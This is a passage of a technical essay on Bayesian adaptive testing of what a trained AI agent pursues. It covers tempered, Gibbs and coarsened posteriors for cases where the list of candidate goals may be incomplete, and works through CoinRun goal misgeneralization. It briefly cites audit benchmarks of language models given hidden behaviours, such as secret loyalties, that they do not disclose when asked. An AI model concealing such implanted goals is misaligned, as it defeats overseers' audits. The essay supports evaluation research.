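# Tempered and Gibbs posteriors in adaptive tests of a trained agent's goals

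## Testing an agent's goal when the list of candidates may be incomplete

An adaptive goal test is a series of experiments to find out what a trained AI agent pursues. The tester starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. She puts the agent in a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, watches what it does, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and uses them to choose the next situation. The method comes from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing experiments by how much information they are likely to yield.

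If the agent's real goal is missing from the list, the ordinary update can still put almost all the probability on one of the listed goals. Statisticians use tempered posteriors (also called power posteriors) and Gibbs posteriors when they doubt that any of their models is exactly right. Both are modified updates that let the tester give the data less weight.

Here, a candidate goal is a hypothesis about what the agent pursues that is precise enough to give a probability to each thing the agent might do in a test. It implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, without requiring the system to represent the goal internally or desire it.

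### Why training does not settle the question

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. It became good at finishing levels. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

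The reward was correct throughout. But in training, the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together, so it would have earned the same reward with either goal.

Agents of this type have an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, which gave some reason to think the wall was its goal. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time. They concluded that the policy's goal was "move right". A tester who had listed only the coin and the wall would have had a sensible list that left out the right answer.

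Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent does. The rest comes from observing the agent in too few situations. Two goals can lead to the same actions in every situation observed so far but different actions elsewhere, so telling them apart requires well-chosen new situations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for picking the environments where a demonstration should reveal most about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But its guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted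 sum of features the learner already knows, which means the right answer is already among the candidates.

Language models raise the same problem. Many reward functions explain a model's outputs equally well, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over them. Asking the model does not resolve the ambiguity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked directly.

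### Two candidates and one update

A small example will serve from here on. A tester has two candidates for an agent like the one in CoinRun:

- Goal C, "reach the coin", predicts that the agent goes to the coin with probability 0.8.
- Goal W, "reach the right-hand wall", predicts that it goes to the coin with probability 0.2.

Both predictions are for a level where the coin and the wall are in different places, and the tester records which one the agent goes to. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

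An agent that pursues the coin can still miss it one time in five, because trained agents stray and their preferences show up as rates. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, then tested them on pairs of objects for 100 episodes per pair and counted which object each agent reached first. To summarise an agent's preferences, they gave every object a score, with the chance of choosing one object over another depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to part of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held back. Avoiding probabilities of 1 and 0 also has a practical benefit, because a candidate that gives an action zero probability is permanently ruled out the first time the agent takes that action, even by accident.

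The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability that it gave to what the agent then did. Write g for a candidate, t for the test and y for the outcome. Bayes' rule turns the *prior*, p(g), into the *posterior*, the probability of the candidate after the observation:

p(g | y, t) = p(g) × p(y | g, t) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

The posterior from one test then serves as the prior for the next.

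With two candidates, it is easier to follow the *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of C's probability to W's. The log odds are zero when the two are equally probable. They rise by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 each time the agent goes to the coin and fall by the same amount each time it goes to the wall. After any number of tests, the log odds equal the prior log odds plus 1.386 times the surplus of coin outcomes over wall outcomes, regardless of their order. This assumes that the agent is not learning during the tests and that, given its goal, the outcomes of different episodes are independent.

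### Choosing the next test

A test is worth running if it is likely to change the probabilities a good deal. To say how much, one needs a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For distributions p and r over the same outcomes it is

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / r(y)]

with the sum running over the outcomes. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and r generally changes the value.

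The *expected information gain* of a test is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, averaged over the outcomes that the tester expects:

EIG(t) = Σ p(y | t) × KL( p(g | y, t) ‖ p(g) )

Here p(y | t) is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) sets out the loop: choose the test with the largest expected gain, observe the result, update the probabilities, and repeat.

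In the running example with even prior odds, if the agent goes to the coin, C moves from 0.5 to 0.8, and the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats. If it goes to the wall, W moves from 0.5 to 0.8 and the divergence is the same, so the average is also 0.193 nats. A test that identified the goal with certainty would yield ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A level with the coin back beside the wall gives no information, because C and W predict the same behaviour there. The loop therefore always picks the separating level when both are available.

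The gain shrinks as the tester becomes surer. Suppose the agent goes to the coin, to the coin again, and then to the wall:

| Outcomes so far | Log odds of C over W | Probability of C | Expected gain of the next test (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| coin | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.126 |
| coin, coin | 2.773 | 0.941 | 0.045 |
| coin, coin, wall | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.126 |

The test whose outcome is hardest to predict may reveal little about the goal, because an outcome can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the goal. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) lists several equivalent forms of the expected information gain, one of which implies that the gain equals the overall uncertainty of the outcome minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew the goal. In the example, that is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193.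 If C and W both predicted a fair coin toss, the outcome would be as uncertain as possible, but the gain would be zero.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated demonstrator that moves around a small grid with patches of mud, water and lava. The learner chooses where each demonstration starts and infers from the demonstrator's actions how bad each type of patch is. One corner of the grid is a "jail" that the demonstrator can't leave. Every action there is equally useless, so the demonstrator chooses at random. An older selection rule, which favors starting points where actions are least predictable, started every demonstration in the jail, so the learner learned nothing. Choosing by expected information gain avoided this problem and outperformed the other rules tested.

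That is a real advantage, but the formula's likelihoods and its forecast of what the agent will do both come from the candidates. The formula does not include the agent's actual behaviour. Barlas and colleagues observe that an experimenter who works this way relies on the model both to choose the experiment and to draw the conclusion.

### An agent that fits neither candidate

Suppose the agent follows a rule that is on neither list, and its true rate of going to the coin, q, is 0.5 or 0.6. Statisticians call this *misspecification*, which means that no candidate gives the true probabilities of the agent's behaviour.

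An agent can get the coin at a rate like that even if the coin isn't its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the way Langosco and colleagues had, and ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude baseline that moved right at every step, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They thought it plausible that the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it run past coins and jump against the right-hand wall.

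Their result also suggests that the prediction for goal W may be wrong. On levels like theirs, an agent heading for the wall would presumably pick up the coin about as often, because the coin is so often on the way. A prediction of 0.2 would then be badly off even if W were the agent's actual goal. Misspecification therefore includes cases where the true goal is on the list but its predicted probabilities are wrong, since the update uses only those probabilities.

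Mixed preferences could produce the same rate. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. C scores the coin 1.386 higher than the wall, and W does the reverse. An agent that scored the coin only 0.405 higher would go to it 60% of the time, and an agent with equal scores would go to it 50% of the time. Both would be ordinary agents that the tester did not think of.

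KL divergence can rank candidates even when all of them are wrong. The *best-fitting candidate* is the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the agent's true behaviour on the tests actually run. If q is 0.6, the divergence is 0.105 nats for C and 0.382 for W, so C fits best, though its prediction is off by 20 percentage points. If q is 0.5, the divergence is 0.223 for both, so they fit equally well. The log odds still move by 1.386 at every observation, just as they would if C or W were true.

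A narrowing posterior also doesn't show that the list of candidates was complete. Bou and colleagues update their distribution over reward functions in rounds. They count its contraction as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and treat any widening as a possible sign of conflict or misspecification. Widening seems a useful signal, but contraction is harder to rely on because the probabilities of C and W always add up to one, so any evidence against W raises the probability of C.

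The two remedies alter the update step. A power posterior raises the likelihood to an exponent η, usually between 0 and 1, so that each observation in the example moves the log odds by η × 1.386 instead of the full 1.386. A Gibbs posterior puts exp(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood, where the loss scores how badly a candidate did on the observation and need not come from a probability model at all. (The literature has no settled letter for the exponent. Barlas and colleagues write ω and Abdulsamad and colleagues write α; it is η from here on.)

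Whether changing the update helps depends on several things that the formulas don't determine. One is how quickly the ordinary update concentrates on C when q is 0.6, and what it does when q is 0.5 and no certainty is justified. Others are whether a smaller η prevents false certainty or only delays it, and which loss would suit a test of goals. Changing the update also changes the expected information gain, so the loop may choose different tests, and experiments are needed to find out whether those tests are better. The tester also has to choose η, either in advance or from the data, and decide when to stop testing and what to report. The hardest question is how much any choice of η can help when the tester's list omits "move right".

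## How the posterior becomes certain of a wrong goal

In the running example the log odds move by 1.386 after every test, whatever the agent is really doing. In the long run, what counts is the average of these moves. If the agent goes to the coin with probability q, the average change per test is

d = q × 1.386 − (1 − q) × 1.386 = (2q − 1) × 1.386

Call d the *drift*. If C is exactly right, q is 0.8 and the drift is 0.832 nats per test. If q is 0.6, neither candidate is right and the drift is 0.277. That is also the gap between the two KL divergences worked out earlier, 0.382 for W and 0.105 for C, and the match is no accident. For any two candidates g and h,

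average change in the log odds of g over h = KL(truth ‖ h) − KL(truth ‖ g)

We can see why by dividing both predictions by the true probability of the outcome, which leaves their ratio unchanged, then taking logarithms and averaging over what the agent really does.

After n independent tests the log odds are roughly n × d, so the odds against the worse-fitting candidate grow exponentially. With a longer list, the odds against each candidate relative to the best-fitting one grow in the same way. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk with the first general treatment, in 1966. Berk showed that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The version of his theorem in *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery* (2013) adds that the probability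 left on everything else falls exponentially with the number of observations. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend the analysis to much larger families of hypotheses. They point out that the posterior can't concentrate on the truth when the truth isn't among the listed hypotheses, because a prior that puts all its probability on those hypotheses keeps the posterior from giving any to others.

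### One candidate fits better

The drift depends only on the difference between the two divergences, not on how badly the winning hypothesis itself fits. In a typical run of 100 tests with q = 0.6, the agent goes to the coin 60 times. Under C, the expected number is about 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so the result is five standard deviations below the prediction. Yet the log odds are 27.7 in favour of C, or about a trillion to one.

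The posterior becomes certain more slowly than it would if C were true. The expected log odds pass 99 to 1 after 17 tests, compared with 6 when q is 0.8. A tester who had calculated the 6-test figure beforehand might notice the delay, but the update itself does not show it.

Individual runs vary around the average, and in some the posterior first becomes certain of the worse candidate goal. Each run starts from even odds, and the table gives the share of runs in which each goal has more than 99% of the probability.

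| True rate of going to the coin | Tests | C above 99% | W above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 60% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 96% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 46% | 46% |

### Both candidates fit equally badly

When q is 0.5 the log odds have no drift, but the probabilities still don't stay near one half. The log odds follow a *random walk*, a sum of equally likely steps up and down, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 tests that distance is 10 steps. Each step changes the odds by a factor of 4, so 10 steps give odds of 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one.

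After 100 tests, the posterior probability of one of two equally wrong goals exceeds 95% in about 76% of runs. In all of those runs it also exceeds 99%, because after an even number of tests the surplus of one outcome over the other is even. A surplus of two gives the favored goal a probability of 0.941, and the next possible surplus, four, gives it 0.996.

A random walk without drift eventually returns to its starting point. Odds of 256 to 1 have about a 69% chance of returning to even within the next 100 tests, after which they may shift to favor the other goal. But a tester who sees 256 to 1 is likely to stop. If she stops when either goal's probability exceeds 99%, she will run 16 tests on average and be equally likely to name C or W.

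When q is 0.6, the same rule stops after about 13 tests on average and selects W, the worse-fitting goal, in 16% of runs. If C were exactly right, the rule would select W in only 0.4% of runs, the error rate that the posterior implies.

### Evolutionary trees

Biologists ran into this problem when using Bayes' rule to infer from DNA how species are related. Their posterior probabilities are often suspiciously high. The first such calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 to one tree for five species of great apes, using only 739 positions of DNA. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, report that researchers now commonly print the probability of a branch only when it is below 100%. Some of these certainties must be spurious, since biologists can get conflicting trees from the same data by changing the assumed model of evolution.

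Yang and Zhu explain the problem with a coin example that is close to the running example. The coin is fair, and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Each toss gives less evidence than a test of C against W, but the posterior still usually becomes nearly certain of one of the wrong hypotheses. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior is between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets. After a million tosses, that share is under 1%.

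They then make one hypothesis slightly better by changing it from 0.4 to 0.42. The posterior must eventually concentrate on the better hypothesis, but after 1,000 tosses the worse one still has more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of such an error stays above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. In their words, the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions, one too low and the other too high. If they are 0.40 and 0.42 and the coin is fair, the posterior favours the better one. C and W err in opposite directions whenever the agent's true rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

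Their simulation most relevant to goal testing includes the true answer among the candidates. They generated DNA for four species from a tree with one very short internal branch and let some positions evolve faster than others, but analysed the data as if every position evolved at the same rate. With 10,000 positions, the true tree had a probability below 1% in 25.0% of data sets, and one of the wrong trees had a probability above 99% in 16.6%. These figures depend on how short the branch is. A goal test has the same structure when the tester has listed the agent's real goal but misjudged how an agent with that goal behaves.

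One could blame the user for leaving out the true model, rather than Bayes' rule. Yang and Zhu take this objection seriously, but they answer that biologists have spent three decades refining their models and that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is a bad property in any method of inference. Adding a hypothesis of 0.5 would fix the coin example, but the same fix for the agent would require the tester to think of the behaviour she left out.

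Huggins and Miller (2023) describe the same instability when several wrong models fit nearly equally well, and warn that it can lead to self-contradictory findings. They propose averaging the posterior over many resampled copies of the data, so that a chance surplus of evidence for one model counts for less.

### The choice of tests decides which candidate fits best

So far the tester has run the same test every time. An adaptive tester chooses each test, and her choices affect which candidate fits best.

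Suppose she has two types of level. On "path" levels the coin is close to the route to the wall, and on "ledge" levels it is high up and hard to reach. She adjusts the predictions of C and W for each type. The agent's real rule, perhaps "move right", is again on neither list. The numbers below are invented.

| | Path level | Ledge level |
|---|---|---|
| C predicts the coin with probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
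| W predicts the coin with probability | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The agent's true rate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average change in log odds per test (nats) | 0.148 towards C | 0.148 towards W |
| Expected gain at even odds (nats) | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Expected gain when C has probability 0.8 (nats) | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Expected gain when W has probability 0.8 (nats) | 0.061 | 0.073 |

C fits the agent better on path levels, and W fits it better on ledge levels. The two candidates tie if the tester runs equal numbers of path and ledge levels. Which candidate fits best therefore depends on which tests are run and how often.

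The lower rows show how the posterior affects which levels the loop tests. At even odds, both types of level have the same expected information gain. Once one goal is ahead, expected information gain is higher for the levels that favour it, which are path levels for C and ledge levels for W. Whichever goal takes an early lead will therefore probably keep it, and from even odds the expected log odds then pass 99 to 1 after about 31 tests. C's worst error is on ledge levels, where it predicts 0.5 and the true rate is 0.2, but the loop runs no ledge levels while C leads.

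Whether this feedback reinforces an early lead or corrects it depends on the agent's true rates, which the tester doesn't know. If those rates were 0.6 on path levels and 0.4 on ledge levels, both drifts would change direction. A lead for C would still bring path levels, but these would now favour W, so the odds would keep returning towards even.

Economists have a general theory of this situation, because people who act on a mistaken model of the world also influence the evidence they get. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies a learner who repeatedly chooses an action, sees a consequence and applies Bayes' rule. It extends Berk's result by showing that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence given how often the learner has taken each action so far. Her beliefs then determine her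 next action, which changes those frequencies. In some cases she settles on one action. In others she keeps switching forever while the share of each action settles down, or the shares never settle. This learner acts for reward and a goal tester acts for information, but the result about beliefs also applies to the tester because it takes the sequence of actions as given.

### Tests that look informative and mislead

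Misspecification also undermines expected information gain as a guide to choosing tests. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that the standard justification for it assumes that one of the candidates generates the data. Without that assumption, the information a test actually provides can fall short of the expected gain.

An update can even lead the tester away from the truth. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) defines a measure that accounts for this, the *expected generalized information gain*. It measures how much closer the change from prior to posterior under the tester's model brings her to the right answer, averaged over what really happens. The generalized gain from a single update is negative if the update leads away from the truth, whereas the ordinary gain can't be negative, because it counts any change in belief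 as information.

Suppose that in the original test from the running example, C's prediction of 0.8 is right, but an agent with goal W picks up the coin on its way 60% of the time. The tester still believes the figure is 20%. Starting from even odds, she expects to gain 0.193 nats. If the agent's goal is C, she does gain 0.193 on average. If its goal is W, she loses 0.362 on average, because most outcomes raise her probability for C. The average of the two is a loss of 0.085 nats, so she would do better to skip the test.

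That conflicts with *Blackwell monotonicity*, a basic principle of experimental design named after the statistician David Blackwell. Under this principle, adding noise to an experiment never makes it worth more. Ignoring the outcome is the extreme case of adding noise, and in the example it is worth zero, which is more than −0.085. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that the principle does not generally hold when the model or the method of inference is wrong. The designs ranked as most informative can then do harm by amplifying the bias and increasing confidence in the wrong conclusion. Callahan and Catanach propose a weaker set of axioms for such cases and prove that the generalized gain satisfies them. A tester can't choose a design by maximising this gain, though, because calculating it requires knowing the agent's true behaviour. Catanach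 and Das suggest checking a design against a set of plausible alternative models, which brings back the problem of deciding which models to include.

There is also reason to expect the loop to select misleading tests more often than chance would. The formula for expected gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew the goal. Overconfident predictions understate that uncertainty and so inflate the gain. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026) show in *DiffBED* that the calculated gain is exactly the true gain, plus the average overconfidence of the predictions, plus any error in the overall uncertainty of the outcome. They argue that the last term usually offsets little of this overconfidence, because averaging over the hypotheses keeps the overall forecast uncertain even where each prediction is far too confident.

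Suppose the tester also has an unusual level, where she thinks an agent with goal C goes to the coin with probability 0.95 and an agent with goal W does so with probability 0.05. The calculated gain is 0.495 nats, compared with 0.193 for her standard level. But if the actual probabilities on the unusual level are 0.60 and 0.40, the true gain is only 0.020 nats. Her overconfidence accounts for the whole difference between the calculated and true gains. The loop still picks the unusual level, because its calculated gain is higher.

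Saravanan and colleagues tested the effect in simulations. In one, the experimenter had to find hidden signal sources by placing sensors. The assumed model was accurate inside eight circles, and everywhere else the real signals were weaker than it predicted. Choosing positions by expected gain often put the sensors outside the circles, and the final estimates were worse than with randomly chosen positions. The random positions had an advantage, though, because they came from a distribution centred on the circles. Picking the position with the highest expected gain out of 1,000 candidates also gave larger errors than picking it out of 5, because a large pool is more likely to contain positions where the model is badly wrong.

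In another simulation, a witness tried to describe a face. In each round, the simulated witness saw four images and ranked the two most similar to the target. The model of the witness used a neural network trained on real faces. Maximising the expected gain produced images of pixel noise, for which the model predicted confident rankings. The calculated gains were high, but the estimates remained almost unrelated to the target, and the posterior concentrated on a wrong face.

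The images in the face experiment had many thousands of adjustable pixels, which gave an optimiser many ways to find weak spots. It has far fewer when a tester chooses among a dozen hand-made levels. A test in which a program generates the levels or prompts is closer to the face experiment.

The proposed remedy, DiffBED, adds a reward for realistic designs, which keeps the tests where the model is probably accurate. It recovered the target far better than plain maximisation. For goal tests, "realistic" would need a careful definition, because the coin and the wall coincide on the levels most like the training levels. It would have to mean something like "similar to levels on which the tester has checked her predictions".

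### How much misspecification adaptive testing tolerates

Adaptive tests do not necessarily go wrong when the model is imperfect. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared choosing tests adaptively with choosing them at random in two sets of simulations. Each method was scored by how well the fitted model predicted outcomes across the whole range of possible tests.

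In the first set, the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the model could represent that curve, it learned faster from adaptive testing than from random testing and reached the same result with both. This was also true of a cubic model, which is more flexible than necessary. When the model allowed only straight lines, its predictions were worse after adaptive testing than after random testing, and the harm grew with the KL divergence between the truth and the best-fitting line.

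The harm in that result came from concentrating the tests in an unrepresentative part of the range, not from feedback between belief and data. In a linear model of this type, the best next test doesn't depend on earlier outcomes, so the experimenter could choose every test in advance.

The second set is closer to a goal test. Simulated people accepted or refused gambles, and the experimenter inferred their preferences from these choices using a model in which people maximise expected utility. When the simulated people did maximise expected utility, adaptive testing was faster and did no harm. When they instead followed *cumulative prospect theory*, a more realistic account in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains, adaptive testing led to systematically worse predictions than random testing. As in the first set, greater misspecification generally did more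 harm, though the relationship was looser.

Sloman and colleagues also found that adaptive testing did as well as random testing when they raised the noise assumed by the straight-line model tenfold. This could have helped by changing which tests were chosen or by making the model's predictions less certain. To separate these effects, they kept the tests chosen under the low-noise assumption and analysed the results under the high-noise one. The improvement was nearly as large, so it came almost entirely from the less certain predictions. Assuming noisier choices also reduced the harm in the gambling simulations. However, each observation then counts for less, so the experimenter learns more slowly even when her model is good.

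## Raising the likelihood to a power

A power posterior is Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the exponent η:

p_η(g | data) = p(g) × p(data | g)^η ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. With η = 0 the data have no effect and the prior stands. The denominator cancels in the ratio of two candidates, and taking logarithms turns the power into a factor:

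log odds after n tests = prior log odds + η × (sum of the n ordinary steps)

At η = 0.25, the log-odds step in the running example shrinks from 1.386 to 0.347, so one visit to the coin raises the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.586 instead of 0.8, and four visits count as much as one does under Bayes' rule. A candidate that gave zero probability to something the agent did still has zero posterior probability after tempering, because zero to any positive power is zero.

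*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) reports that some early work used exponents below 1 even when the model was correct, because they made it easier to prove that the posterior converges to the truth. Researchers have more recently hoped that such exponents also help when the model is wrong.

### What a fixed exponent delays

When q is 0.6, the log odds drift towards C by η × 0.277 per test. The expected log odds pass 99 to 1 after 17 tests at η = 1 and after 67 tests at η = 0.25. Certainty takes 1/η times as many tests, but the posterior still becomes certain of the same candidate, because multiplying the drift by a positive number can't change its sign. The delay also affects a tester whose candidate C is exactly right. At η = 0.25 she needs 23 tests, compared with 6 under Bayes' rule.

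When q is 0.5, the tempered log odds follow the random walk of the previous section, without drift. Their typical distance from the start after n tests is η × 1.386 × √n, so they need 1/η² times as many tests as the ordinary log odds to move as far, or 16 times as many at η = 0.25. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the two equally wrong goals has passed a given probability.

| | η = 1, 100 tests | η = 0.25, 100 tests | η = 0.25, 1,600 tests |
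|---|---|---|---|
| One goal above 95% | 76% | 37% | 82% |
| One goal above 99% | 76% | 19% | 75% |

The outer columns differ slightly because the log odds move in steps, and a small step can cross a threshold by less than a large one. For the same reason, the 95% row is already back at 76% after about 900 tests.

A fixed exponent can make the tester less likely to name W by mistake. Suppose she again stops as soon as either goal passes 99%. When q is 0.6, setting η = 0.25 reduces the share of runs in which she names W from 16% to 0.3%, but raises the average number of tests from 13 to about 70. When q is 0.5, it raises the average from 16 tests to 196, and she is still equally likely to name C or W.

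She could have had the same protection without an exponent. From even prior odds, 99 to 1 at η = 0.25 corresponds to 99⁴ to 1 under Bayes' rule, or about 96 million to one. If she kept η = 1 and demanded those odds, she would stop at the same test. So with two candidates and one repeated test, a constant exponent is just a stricter standard of proof. (In an adaptive loop the two can come apart, because the exponent also affects which test comes next.)

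Fixed exponents can help more when the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as the weight an agent puts on coins. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove that under standard conditions the power posterior ends up centred where the ordinary posterior is, but as wide as if there had been ηn observations instead of n. The extra width can be useful because, as Wu and Martin explain, a wrong model can make the posterior far too narrow compared with how much its centre varies from one data set to the next. The posterior's width and the variation in its centre shrink at the same rate, so for a single weight one constant η can make them match and keep them matched as data accumulate. The resulting interval covers the best-fitting weight as often as it should, which is useful only if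 that weight is meaningful. With a short list of separate goals, there is no width to correct, and no constant η keeps the tester from becoming certain.

Avella Medina and colleagues also give a reason to prefer exponents below 1. They suppose that a researcher gives a small probability to her model being wrong, and ask which exponent brings the power posterior closest on average, in KL divergence, to the posterior she should have had. In large samples this exponent is below 1, and it falls as the misspecification gets worse. But their analysis assumes that the probability of misspecification shrinks in proportion to 1/n as data accumulate. This makes it hard to apply to a goal test, because running more tests doesn't make it less likely that the tester left "move right" off her list.

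### An exponent that falls as tests accumulate

To keep the posterior from ever becoming certain, the exponent has to fall as the number of tests grows. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such an exponent from an assumption about how the data went wrong. They imagine idealised data that really do come from one of the hypotheses, and treat the observed data as a slightly corrupted copy. Bayes' rule assumes that the two are identical. The *coarsened posterior* assumes only that they are close, in the sense that the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the idealised ones is below some tolerance. Since one rarely knows the right tolerance, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. (This α sets the tolerance and is not itself the exponent.)

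The result is approximately a power posterior with exponent

η = α / (α + n)

after n tests. Roughly speaking, the idealised frequencies scatter around a candidate's predictions with a variance proportional to 1/n, and the corruption adds scatter proportional to 1/α. The total, 1/n + 1/α, is what one would get from a sample of nα/(α + n) observations. When n is small compared with α, this is close to n and the update is almost Bayes' rule. As n grows it approaches α, so a tester with α = 10 never has the equivalent of more than ten tests.

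That bounds the log odds. With even prior odds, the log odds equal nα/(α + n) times the average ordinary step. As n grows, the first factor approaches α and the average step approaches the drift d, so the log odds approach αd. With α = 10 and q = 0.6, the limit is 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1, and the probability of C levels off at 0.94. α = 10 suits this agent because it allows for a divergence of about 0.1 nats, and C's divergence from the agent's behaviour is 0.105 nats.

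When q is 0.5, the drift is zero and the posterior goes back to the prior, because the surplus of one outcome over the other grows only like √n while the exponent shrinks like 1/n.

| True rate of going to the coin | Bayes' rule or fixed η, very many tests | Coarsened posterior with α = 10, very many tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (C exactly right) | certain of C | C at 0.9998 |
| 0.6 | certain of C | C at 0.94 |
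| 0.5 | usually near certainty, for C or W by chance | C at 0.5 |

The protection is weak at first. With q at 0.5, one goal has more than 95% of the probability after 8 tests in 29% of runs, the same as under Bayes' rule. After 100 tests, this happens in about 2% of runs, compared with 76% under Bayes' rule, and after 1,000 tests it happens in almost none.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the idea with a similar example. An experimenter compares the hypothesis that a success rate is exactly 0.5 with the hypothesis that it could be anything. She wants to tolerate corruption of about two percentage points, which by their rule means α = 1,250. When the observed rate is 0.51, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects 0.5, while the coarsened posterior continues to favour it. When the rate is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects 0.5, given enough data. So the method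 can still reject a badly wrong hypothesis if a better one is available, but a goal tester may not have a better one.

A drawback is that the tester can't become certain of a true candidate either. In the running example this hardly matters, because with α = 10 a true C still reaches 4,096 to 1. But the limit on the odds depends on how much the candidates' predictions differ. If C predicted the coin with probability 0.6 and W with probability 0.4, and C were exactly right, the odds would never settle above 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69 for C, no matter how many tests were run. Many weak tests therefore don't add up to strong evidence under the coarsened posterior, as they eventually would under Bayes' rule. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of coarsened posteriors is that they can be less concentrated than one would like, for instance if there is less misspecification than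 expected.

Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) raise other objections in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. They found that coarsening is robust in many scenarios but has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations. They also object that choosing α can take dozens of long simulation runs, though the computation is trivial for a short list of goals. The lack of a guarantee is more worrying, particularly because the derivation above assumes repeated draws from one distribution, while an adaptive tester keeps changing the test.

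A tester with a constant η can temper each new observation as it arrives and use the result as the next prior. If the exponent falls with n, she must instead return to the original prior and apply the current exponent to all the data. If she applies α/(α + n) only to the newest observation, the earlier ones keep their larger weights and the expected log odds grow without limit, roughly as αd × ln n. With α = 10 and q = 0.6, the expected log odds would pass the level corresponding to 99 to 1 after 45 tests.

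### Tempering compared with assuming a noisier agent

A tester who thinks her predictions are too confident could also make the predictions themselves less confident. A common model of an imperfect agent is the *softmax* agent, which chooses action a with probability

p(a | g) = exp(β Q_g(a)) / Z_g(β)

Here Q_g(a) is the value of the action under goal g, and Z_g(β) is the sum of exp(β Q_g(a)) over all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the agent's *rationality*. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. The formula gives C's prediction of 0.8 if the coin is worth 1, the wall is worth 0 and β is ln 4.

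It is tempting to think that raising the likelihood to the power η is the same as replacing β by ηβ. Compare the two:

- Power likelihood: exp(ηβ Q_g(a)) / Z_g(β)^η
- Noisier agent: exp(ηβ Q_g(a)) / Z_g(ηβ)

The numerators are equal but the normalising constants are not. The power likelihood equals the noisier agent's likelihood multiplied by

c_g = Σ p(a | g)^η

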